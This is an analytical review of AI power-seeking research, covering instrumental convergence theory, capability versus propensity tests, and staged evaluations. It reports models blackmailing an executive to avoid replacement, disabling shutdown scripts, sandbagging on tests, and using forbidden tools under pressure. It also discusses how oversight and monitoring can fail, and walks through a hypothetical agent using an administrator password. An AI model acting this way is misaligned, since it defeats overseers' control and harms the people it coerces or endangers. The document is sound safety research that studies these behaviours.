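Training selects particular behaviour, so a count of all possible goals may be a poor guide to how a trained model behaves. The reward used in training may also not become the model's goal, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common but does not guarantee that the model will pursue reward in new situations. There is also little reason to think that a language model's behaviour is optimal for any simple reward function.

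Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument requires only that an agent's way of making decisions be retargetable, not that it be optimal. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that for every setting that leads an agent to shut down, *n* rearrangements of that setting lead it to stay on, and that no two shutdown settings share any of these. Then among all the rearrangements of any given setting, at least *n* times as many lead to staying on as to shutting down. An agent that maximises reward can meet this condition, and so can one that picks an outcome at random, but an agent that shuts down whatever its settings does not.

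The argument also connects power-seeking to skill. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can redirect it to outcomes elsewhere. Go-Explore, a better explorer, can reach many more outcomes, so its designers can redirect it towards them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become easier to redirect as they improve, and that most reward settings will then produce agents that seek power.

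Their result is still a count of possible settings, and to predict what a model will do, we need to know what its training rewarded. A taxi can drive to thousands of addresses, so nearly all possible instructions would send it somewhere other than the depot. It goes to the depot anyway when its driver's shift ends, so we can't predict where it will go without knowing the driver's instructions.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by considering only the goals that fit everything an agent did in training. Their example is the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

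Suppose a trained agent enters a completely new situation, in which it can shut down or stay on. Rearranging the rewards for states it never visited in training does not change how well a goal fits that training, so the counting argument applies to these states. If staying on lets the agent reach *n* states that it could revisit indefinitely, and the agent is patient enough, then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 per cent.

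Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit the training. Rewards cannot be negative, and the agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The assumption of random choice seems especially doubtful. The CoinRun agent learned a simple rule, running to the end, though many stranger goals would have fitted its training equally well. A developer can also include shutdown in training, and then the reward for shutdown can no longer vary freely among the goals that fit.

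*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training itself could favour goals that lead to power-seeking. A model with an unintended goal might behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. This behaviour would earn high rewards, which would strengthen the goal behind it. Once the model detected that training was over, it might seek power more openly. The argument assumes that the model already has a far-reaching goal and can recognise when supervision ends. Other motives could also earn high rewards, and theory has not settled which motives training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, for example, describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis about a model's motives, because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about means.

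### Gallow's objection

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires, and asks what such an agent would rationally do. If the agent has *n* options, an option is convergent in a weak sense if the agent's probability of choosing it is greater than 1 in *n*. Gallow finds that the agent leans in this way towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more choices later, but finds no general lean towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

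*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, contrary to another of Bostrom's claims.

Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would only delay the delivery. Having more choices later is also not always the same as having more power in the everyday sense. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

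The disadvantages of seeking power matter as much for an ordinary deployed agent. Suppose the accounts agent's login expires while it is processing a batch of invoices. Finishing tonight is worth 10 units to it, and asking for a new login would delay the work until tomorrow, when finishing is worth 8. An administrator's password in a shared document would work 95 per cent of the time, so using it is worth 9.5 on average, minus whatever weight the agent's training gave to avoiding unauthorised access. If that weight is more than 1.5, the agent will ask. If nobody is there to ask and the batch is worthless tomorrow, the weight would have to be more than 9.5 to stop it from using the password. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how an agent with the same goals could respect or exceed its permissions depending on the circumstances.

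*Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* offers perhaps the best reply to such doubts. It defends a version of the thesis but accepts that it may be of limited use for predicting behaviour. In many situations no option clearly gives more power than another, as when an agent must choose between a larger budget and access to more files. The thesis should predict behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would presumably help with almost any goal and the agent would have little to lose by taking it. If that is right, the thesis is much less useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that does routine work, such as processing invoices.

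### Thorstad's objections

*What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier working paper by Thorstad, raised five challenges to theorems of this kind. The 2026 paper focuses on the theorem about optimal policies.

One of its objections is that avoiding shutdown differs from trying to take power from people. An agent that wants to save whales may resist shutdown because it can't save them once it is off, and the theorem is compatible with that agent not trying to take power from anyone. This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's conclusion. The objection matters less for whether deployed models seek power, because an agent that resists an authorised shutdown is keeping a freedom that nobody granted it, whatever its purpose.

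Another objection concerns how the theorem counts states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, and counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

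Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests a reply. In part of it, the reward depends only on the items the player carries, such as keys and swords, so many different screens count as the same outcome. If training gives a model no reason to distinguish between sheep-counting states, all of Dreamland could likewise count as a single outcome. But applying the theorem to a real model would then require knowing which differences its training had taught it to respond to, as well as which options it had.

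Thorstad also objects that rearranged goals are little help in predicting how an actual agent will behave. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder produces many more rearrangements that favour crime. None of this makes Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. The best answer, found in Krakovna and Kramar's work, is that training may not determine what a model values in situations unlike those in its training. People learn about robbery as they grow up, but an office could give a model kinds of access that its training did not cover.

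Thorstad doubts that modern language models generalise so badly. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that the model understands what people mean by such an instruction, but a model may act differently as an agent with tools than its answers suggest.

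### Power-seeking that serves no plan

Much of this theory concerns agents that seek power because it would help them achieve something else. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that models could also seek power when doing so makes no sense as a plan. Reinforcement learning could make power-seeking a habit if gaining access often helped a model complete its training tasks. Taylor also points to persona selection, Anthropic's proposal that a language model is best understood as an author or actor able to simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant people talk to. A character that drew on stories about rebellious machines might try to escape its developers simply because such characters do.

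Taylor expects such tendencies to be dangerous when combined with uneven abilities. A model may be excellent at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. For example, it might break out of a company's network and copy itself to a rented server, then stop running at the end of the month because it had no way to pay the rent. It would still have breached the company's security, even though its plan had no chance of working. Taylor argues that this danger could arrive before models can make sensible plans for taking power, and that safety work should focus more on controlling which options models have.

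If Taylor is right, a model's having nothing to gain from power is only weak evidence that it won't seek it. Theories of rational choice would also fail to predict some power-seeking, and people would find it only by observing what models do.

### What theory predicts about a named model

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues that the thesis may be too unclear to have made any real predictions. This is a fair criticism of the claim that a "wide range" of agents will seek power, because that claim would be true whether or not a particular agent took the password. The theory is more useful when it specifies the circumstances in which agents are likely to seek power. The accounts agent should be more likely to exceed its permissions if extra access would help it finish, if asking is slow or impossible, and if its training penalised unauthorised access only lightly. Experiments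 can test each prediction by changing one condition at a time.

There are weaker theoretical grounds for expecting an agent to seek long-term power if its aims end with its task. An agent that only aims to finish tonight's invoices, for example, has no use for an account that will still work next month. A secret account would be useful if the agent had an aim that outlasted the job, but whether training has given a particular model such an aim cannot be deduced from the number of goals it might have had.

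The theory also doesn't predict how often a given model will seek power. The theorems contain nothing about any particular model's training, so they apply equally to all models or to none, and somebody who knew only the theory would have to make the same prediction for each. Yet the models in Gray Swan's tests differed enormously in how often they cheated.

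## Tests of what models can do

Testers can measure a particular model's abilities, which cannot be worked out from theory. One ability that would help a power-seeking model is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to another computer and keeps running there. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of methods for testing AI systems, lists it among the safety-critical abilities, along with hacking and deception.

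### How testers run a capability test

In a simple test of replication, the tester might build a practice network and put the agent on one of its machines, with a command line, an ordinary user's login and a dummy file that stands in for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The tester tells the agent to copy the file to a second machine and start a program there that will keep running if the first machine is lost. A script then switches off the first machine, and the run counts as a success if the program still responds. The tester may also give partial credit for milestones such as gaining administrator rights, since a model that fails at the last step is much closer to succeeding than one that never finds the second machine.

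The tester then tries to get the best performance out of the model. Grey and Segerie describe several methods, including better scaffolds and tools, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on worked examples. Testers can also vary what they give the agent, from almost nothing to everything that might help. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google's policy for managing severe risks from its models, also includes giving the model more computing power while it runs.

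Giving the model several tries also changes what the score means. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of single runs will succeed at least once in ten runs about 97 per cent of the time. The 97 per cent figure is relevant if an agent could fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, and the 30 per cent figure if it would get only one chance.

The score may be too low, even though people usually treat it as close to the model's best because the tester orders the act and supplies so much help. Google warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk. According to Grey and Segerie, seemingly trivial changes to a prompt's format can alter performance, and a test can confirm that a model has an ability but never prove that it lacks one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that several moderate abilities may be enough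 for effective action when a workflow combines them, so a model could fail separate tests of hacking and planning and still be dangerous in a system that uses both abilities well.

### Attempt and success

For an agent in a given situation, the chance that it gains power by some act is the product of two factors:

P(act succeeds) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

P(attempt) is the agent's propensity for the act in that situation, and P(success | attempt) is its capability. In a capability test, the tester tells the agent to attempt the act, so the score estimates only P(success | attempt) and doesn't measure how often the agent would attempt the act without being told to.

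The table shows the chance of a successful act for two test scores and three propensities.

| Success rate when ordered to try | Never attempts it | Attempts it once in 1,000 opportunities | Always attempts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.09% | 90% |

If a model succeeds at a task in 1 per cent of its attempts, the chance that it will both try and succeed can't exceed 1 per cent, however likely it is to try. If it succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts, that chance could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent. A low score can therefore reassure us even if we don't know the model's propensities, but a high score can't show that the model will attempt the task.

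A low score is reassuring only about a single attempt. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of success that could make 100 independent attempts unnoticed would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The size of the test also matters, because a model that fails all of 100 runs could still have a true success rate of about 3 per cent. Nor does a low score rule out frequent attempts. An agent that repeatedly tries and fails to take administrator rights is still seeking power, and it may cause damage in the process.

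An AI may also succeed at a different rate when told to attempt something than when it does so on its own. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a model in which success is most likely when a propensity lies within a certain range. For example, an agent that is too cautious might give up on a break-in at the first error message, while a reckless one might set off an alarm. A tester's order could make an agent more persistent.

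Capability tests sometimes reveal a propensity by accident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that went beyond the intended boundaries of an internal hacking test without being told to. The evidence came from what the models did outside their task, and their task scores would not have shown it.

### What a pass implies about willingness

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a model is willing to copy itself without permission, meaning that it would do so unprompted in some realistic situation. Bayes' theorem says how far a pass in the replication test should change their mind:

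odds of willing after a pass = odds before × P(pass | willing) ÷ P(pass | unwilling)

If someone starts out thinking there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model is willing, the odds are 1 to 9. A willing model and an unwilling one of equal skill should both pass about 90 per cent of the time, since both were told to copy the file. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a pass leaves the odds at 1 to 9, just as passing a lock-picking exam doesn't help to show whether someone is a burglar or an honest locksmith.

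A pass would be evidence of willingness if unwilling models often refused to take part. If refusals lowered their pass rate to 45 per cent, half the rate of willing models, a pass would raise the chance that this model is willing from 10 to 18 per cent. But testers try to prevent refusals because a refusal hides the ability they want to measure, and the more refusals they prevent, the weaker a pass is as evidence of willingness.

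### Apollo Research's study of scheming

In December 2024, Apollo Research published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, one of the most widely discussed studies of whether models scheme, or covertly pursue goals that their developers or users do not share. In its main design, as Summerfield and colleagues describe it, the testers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve the goal "at all costs" because "nothing else matters". The model then found signs that its developers wanted something incompatible with this goal, and learned that it could take an unethical step, such as switching off the mechanism that oversaw it. In some cases models took the step to pursue their goal.

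The study's abstract reports that five models demonstrated the ability to scheme: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Today's best models are much stronger than these five and can presumably scheme too, but that doesn't show how often they would.

The title claims only that the models are capable of scheming, and the design seems adequate to support that, since one clear case of a model working out that it could disable the oversight and then doing so is enough to show the ability. The abstract also says that models "readily engage in such behaviours", which is a claim about propensity. The strong wording matters much more to this second claim, because telling a model that nothing else matters makes it much more likely to attempt the act. This helps to test whether the model can carry out the act, but it makes the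 resulting rate a poor guide to what the model would do under an ordinary instruction. Runs without that wording are better evidence of propensity, and a model disabling its oversight in those runs would be more worrying than one doing so after being ordered to succeed at all costs.

Summerfield and colleagues, who also criticise other research on scheming, cite the title as an example of language implying that current models already scheme. This seems a little unfair, since such a test can establish that a model is "capable" of scheming. But readers may still take the title that way, because people who call somebody "capable of murder" rarely mean only that the person is physically able to kill.

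### METR's finding on means

More recent evidence comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models and assesses their risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered separately whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

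METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) bases this judgement on evidence that includes six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and they completed tasks that would take a person weeks. METR also used information from the companies about the work agents were doing for them. Agents did best at software work in which progress is easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do, which would explain why they could start a rogue deployment but not protect it.

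Agents could start a small rogue deployment, but this finding does not show how often they would try. METR used other evidence, including records of incidents, to assess motive. The agents could not protect a large rogue deployment, which limits the danger whatever their motives were, as long as the company was looking for one.

That limit applied to the models of February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and companies have released stronger models since. Low scores can go out of date quickly. Grey and Segerie write that leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, when it came out in late 2024. A couple of months later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent.

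Any of the companies could also have left the project silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR let them redact details. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that it noted any redaction it considered highly relevant to them.

### Does ability bring willingness with it?

Summerfield and colleagues accept that a dangerous ability creates a risk even if the model has no inclination to use it. But they consider this risk "of a different order" from the risk posed by a model that tends to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

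A model that can take over servers can be dangerous even if it fully complies with instructions. It would take them over for a criminal as well as for its owner, and it might also do harm if an employer carelessly told it to finish a job by any means. These are good reasons to protect such a model from theft and misuse, but they don't show that it would seek power on its own account.

A second reply is that greater ability makes seeking power more worthwhile, so P(attempt) rises with P(success | attempt). For example, if the accounts agent whose login has expired has only a 70 per cent chance of getting in with the administrator's password, an attempt is worth 7 units on average and waiting is worth 8, so the agent will wait even if its training gave it no reluctance to break rules. If greater skill raises that chance to 95 per cent, as in the earlier example, an attempt is worth 9.5, and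 the agent will take the password unless its reluctance is worth more than 1.5 units.

In the example, the test measures the 95 per cent but not the agent's reluctance, which determines whether it takes the password. The reply also leaves out that greater skill can improve the permitted options. If a more capable agent could find the right person and get a new login within the hour, waiting might be worth 9.6, and the agent would no longer have a reason to take the password. The calculation also assumes that the agent weighs benefits and drawbacks in this way, which a language model may not do.

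There is little evidence on whether capability and propensity rise together. Summerfield and colleagues say that we don't know how the two are related or how either grows with a model's size, and that researchers need to test for them separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, says that unsafe propensities "tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale". If so, capability scores would predict them poorly. In Gray Swan's tests of cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated least, which also gives little support to the idea that propensity simply rises with capability.

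People give more capable agents longer jobs, wider permissions and less supervision to get the most value out of them. A more capable model could therefore seek power more often in use than its predecessor because it has more opportunities, even if its propensity in every situation is the same. That is a reason for a firm to check again whenever it extends an agent's permissions, but the firm would still need to know the propensities to estimate how often the agent would seek power.

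### Deliberate underperformance

A low score is reassuring only if the model was not sandbagging, which is researchers' term for doing badly on purpose. A sandbagging model could score 1 per cent in the test and succeed 90 per cent of the time in use.

Summerfield and colleagues describe two studies of this. In the study that introduced the term, researchers told a model to answer incorrectly when the correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. Summerfield and colleagues point out that we would also expect this result if models simply follow instructions.

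The other was part of Apollo Research's 2024 study. The testers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematics research, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is more troubling, because nobody had told the model to give wrong answers. But the testers had supplied both the goal and a reason to fail, so the result shows that a model can sandbag when given a motive. It does not show that models do this in ordinary capability tests, and concluding that they do would repeat the mistake of inferring a propensity from a capability.

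Sandbagging would also make failing a capability test a worse sign than passing it. Suppose again that there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model is willing to copy itself without permission. Suppose also that models of equal skill pass the replication test 90 per cent of the time when they try, but willing models hide their ability half of the time and so pass only 45 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is willing from 10 to about 5 per cent, while a failure raises it to about 38 per cent, because 55 per cent of willing models fail and only 10 per cent of unwilling ones do. In this invented example, a failed test is least reliable as reassurance about the models that would be most dangerous.

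Testers can partly guard against a model that holds back on tests by fine-tuning it to complete the task. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompts alone do not, and holding back should be harder while training rewards success. Testers can also compare test scores with the model's performance at work. To judge whether a model can speed up AI research, Google may look at both test results and how much its own research has accelerated. Similarly, a model that did weeks of good programming for a company and then failed an easy hacking task would be suspicious.

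A model's written reasoning may also reveal deception. METR found that the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it is likely to work. Monitoring is less helpful against sandbagging than against a complicated plot, though, because deciding to give a wrong answer may take very little reasoning.

### Capability thresholds as triggers for precaution

AI companies nevertheless use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. This can be sensible even if nobody knows whether the model would misbehave. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10,000 units. If the model would succeed in 90 per cent of attempts, the safeguard is worth its cost as long as the chance of an attempt is above 1 in 9,000. If the model's chance of success is below 1 in 10,000, the safeguard isn't worth its cost even if the model is certain to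 try once. A company can therefore leave the safeguard out while the model is clearly incapable and add it once the model becomes capable, without claiming that an attempt is likely.

One threshold in Google's framework concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own deployment. A model crosses it when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Google then regularly assesses the risk, and may accept it because the safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. If a model has reached none of the framework's thresholds, Google accepts the risk because the model should lack the necessary abilities.

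Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A system crosses it when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that would greatly raise the odds of a later catastrophe, "if directed toward this goal". The threshold therefore concerns what the system could do, not what it is inclined to do. Anthropic recommends that developers whose systems cross it make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument may rest mostly on the systems' limited abilities. As those limits become harder to rely on, it will probably need other support, such as restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the models lack a propensity to deceive or sabotage.

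OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in hacking. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*, so the extra monitoring began when the company knew only that Astra might have the ability. A wider slowdown in OpenAI's training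 that summer, however, was also a response to an actual incident.

A power-seeking model would need other abilities besides hacking, and tests for some of them are less developed. When OpenAI introduced the two levels in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it was still working on tests for areas including autonomous replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in late September 2026 OpenAI was also still working on a framework for the evidence of safety that it thinks developers should have before they continue a major training run.

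## Staged scenarios that tempt models to seek power

Researchers use staged scenarios to find out how often a model would try to misbehave without being told to. These are invented situations that give the model a motive and an opportunity to do so.

For the accounts agent, a tester might write a few dozen emails for an imaginary firm and connect the model to a mock-up of the firm's systems. Halfway through a batch of invoices, the agent's login expires. One email contains an administrator's password, and another says that only the IT department may use it. The agent can log in with the password, ask for a new login or stop working. The tester runs the scenario 100 times, and the share of runs in which the agent uses the password is an estimate of P(attempt) in this one situation. The password should be easy to find and use, because otherwise an agent that never noticed it would get the same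 score as one that chose not to use it.

The tester also has to decide how strong to make the motive. An agent whose login still works has no reason to use the password. If the emails say that the firm will go bankrupt unless the invoices go out within the hour, and nobody in IT is answering, the tester has come close to ordering the agent to use the password. Much of the disagreement about published scenarios is over how close they come to such an order.

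The approach has a forerunner in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), which tested whether models would use morally dubious tactics to reach their goals.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known staged scenario is from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers placed a model inside a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the person behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. The model, which had not been told to blackmail anyone, could accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

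The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme version of the scenario, most of the models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

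The story included a threat of replacement and a conflict between the company's plans and the goal in the model's instructions, either of which could give a model a motive. The researchers also ran versions with only one of these features, and found that either could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. The models did not blackmail anyone when both features were absent, so they weren't simply exploiting any secret they came across. The version with only the threat is more troubling for anyone worried about long-term power-seeking, because blackmail there is harder to explain as a way of finishing an assigned task.

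In another variant, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean that tests understate the danger, because models behave better when they think they are being tested. But the researchers could not assign the model's belief at random, so something in a run may have led the model both to treat the story as real and to resort to blackmail.

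*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents being in a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Recognising the test had apparently prevented some blackmail, though the model still declined in most runs.

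According to Nolan, the 2025 study acknowledged that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real deployments usually offer better alternatives. The study also called the version with the emergency alert "extremely contrived".

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, later proposed an explanation for Claude 4's behaviour. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of chat without tools. Faced with a company's email system and a scandal, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction might. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude. They also trained an experimental model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This cut the blackmail rate from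 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

If this explanation is right, Claude 4 was probably not considering its own survival in any general way. The model would still be dangerous in a real company whose emails resembled the plot of a thriller.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published a much simpler test in 2025. An agent works through a list of maths problems by running a command that fetches the next one. Partway through, it learns that running the command again will start a shutdown script. It can run the command anyway or look for a way to keep working, such as disabling the script.

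*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises Palisade's fullest study, which covered 13 models. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later questions despite the shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) re-examined an earlier version of the test, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown would stop it from finishing the job. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each variant 1,000 times.

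| What the agent was told | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

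With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. Since Gemini never resisted under those prompts, its true rate of resistance to them is probably below 0.3 per cent, by the statistical rule of three. Google DeepMind concluded that the agents had resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which took priority. If a drive to survive had been the cause, resistance should have been strongest when the agent learned that it would be wiped and replaced, but it wasn't.

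Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Thorstad reports that a request to comply reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and 0 per cent in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when Palisade specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2 per cent when shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in its set-up than the prompts it had written itself. The two groups disagree less about the cause than their results suggest, since Palisade also attributes much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks rather than an overall motive to survive.

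Ambiguity is a better explanation for the 7 per cent than for the 84 per cent. In the discussion below the write-up, one reader compared the second version to a maths quiz in which you have been told to let go of your pen if anyone tries to take it. Few people would then hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because the problems were very easy and the shutdown notice was sudden and dramatic. Among the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of those without a warning and 89 per cent of those with one.

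Neither figure is a rate of power-seeking as defined here. In the first version, nobody had told the agent to allow a shutdown, so it is unclear what freedom it lacked. In the second, the agent had clear notice, but Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even harmlessly listing files. The only runs that qualify are those in which an agent with clear notice tried to disable or rename the shutdown script, which is task-bound power-seeking.

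Another reader objected that this is what instrumental convergence predicts. An agent with a task has a reason to avoid shutdown, and nobody can write a prompt that rules out every other harmful step that might help with a task. The researchers answered that a motive that comes with the task is much easier to deal with than one a model carries from job to job, because a standing instruction that shutdown always comes first could override it. Both points seem right. The experiment shows that one sentence can fix this problem, but a firm would have to anticipate the problem to write that sentence in time.

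Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's results provide little evidence about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the test, it was a single study of a single task, one of the 13 models accounted for most of the stubborn resistance, and Google DeepMind's wording eliminated resistance in the models it tried. The lack of harm matters less for whether deployed models seek power, since an agent that disables a shutdown script while solving maths problems has still exceeded its permissions. The reliance on one study of one task matters a great deal, because few real jobs require an agent to fetch maths problems with a command that also shuts it down.

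### Forbidden tools and rising pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios set in many kinds of workplace. They cover hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes gathering resources, self-copying and dominating other agents. Each scenario gives an agent a job and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one dangerous. The agent's instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so a model can choose the dangerous one even if it could not carry out the dangerous act by itself.

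The safe tool never works. Each time the agent calls it, it returns an error that the agent can't fix. The agent then receives up to 12 messages that press it to finish, each more urgent than the last and sent by increasingly senior people. There are six kinds of pressure, and each scenario runs once with each kind:

- a deadline
- financial losses
- a shortage of computing power and other resources
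- threats to the agent's own future
- offers of more authority and influence
- a falling chance that anybody will notice a violation

The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at least once. In another version, the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings. For example, they replaced a name that referred to forcing an escalation of privileges with one that referred to enabling direct access to logs.

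| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool at almost the same rate, but under pressure Claude used it in 12 per cent of scenarios and Gemini in 78 per cent. Testing only without pressure would have missed this difference. The misuse didn't come from confusion about the rules, since the models answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time when Sehwag and colleagues asked whether they were allowed to use the dangerous tools.

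The scores under pressure are high partly because the benchmark counts an agent as giving in if it does so at any of 13 stages (the calm one and the 12 messages). An agent with a 5 per cent chance of giving in at each stage will do so at least once in 49 per cent of scenarios. This is not the whole explanation, because agents that gave in did so early, after two or three messages on average. But the scenarios are unusual, because the agent's only legitimate tool stays broken while its managers keep writing, and in most offices someone would eventually fix the tool or drop the job.

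Only part of the total score concerns power-seeking, since an agent that uses a forbidden chemistry tool breaks a rule but doesn't necessarily gain anything. The self-proliferation scenarios are more relevant, and in them the rate under pressure ranged from 8.8 per cent for o3 to 90.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are still mostly evidence of task-bound power-seeking, because the dangerous tool always completes the job. The agents most often justified using the tool by saying that the job required it.

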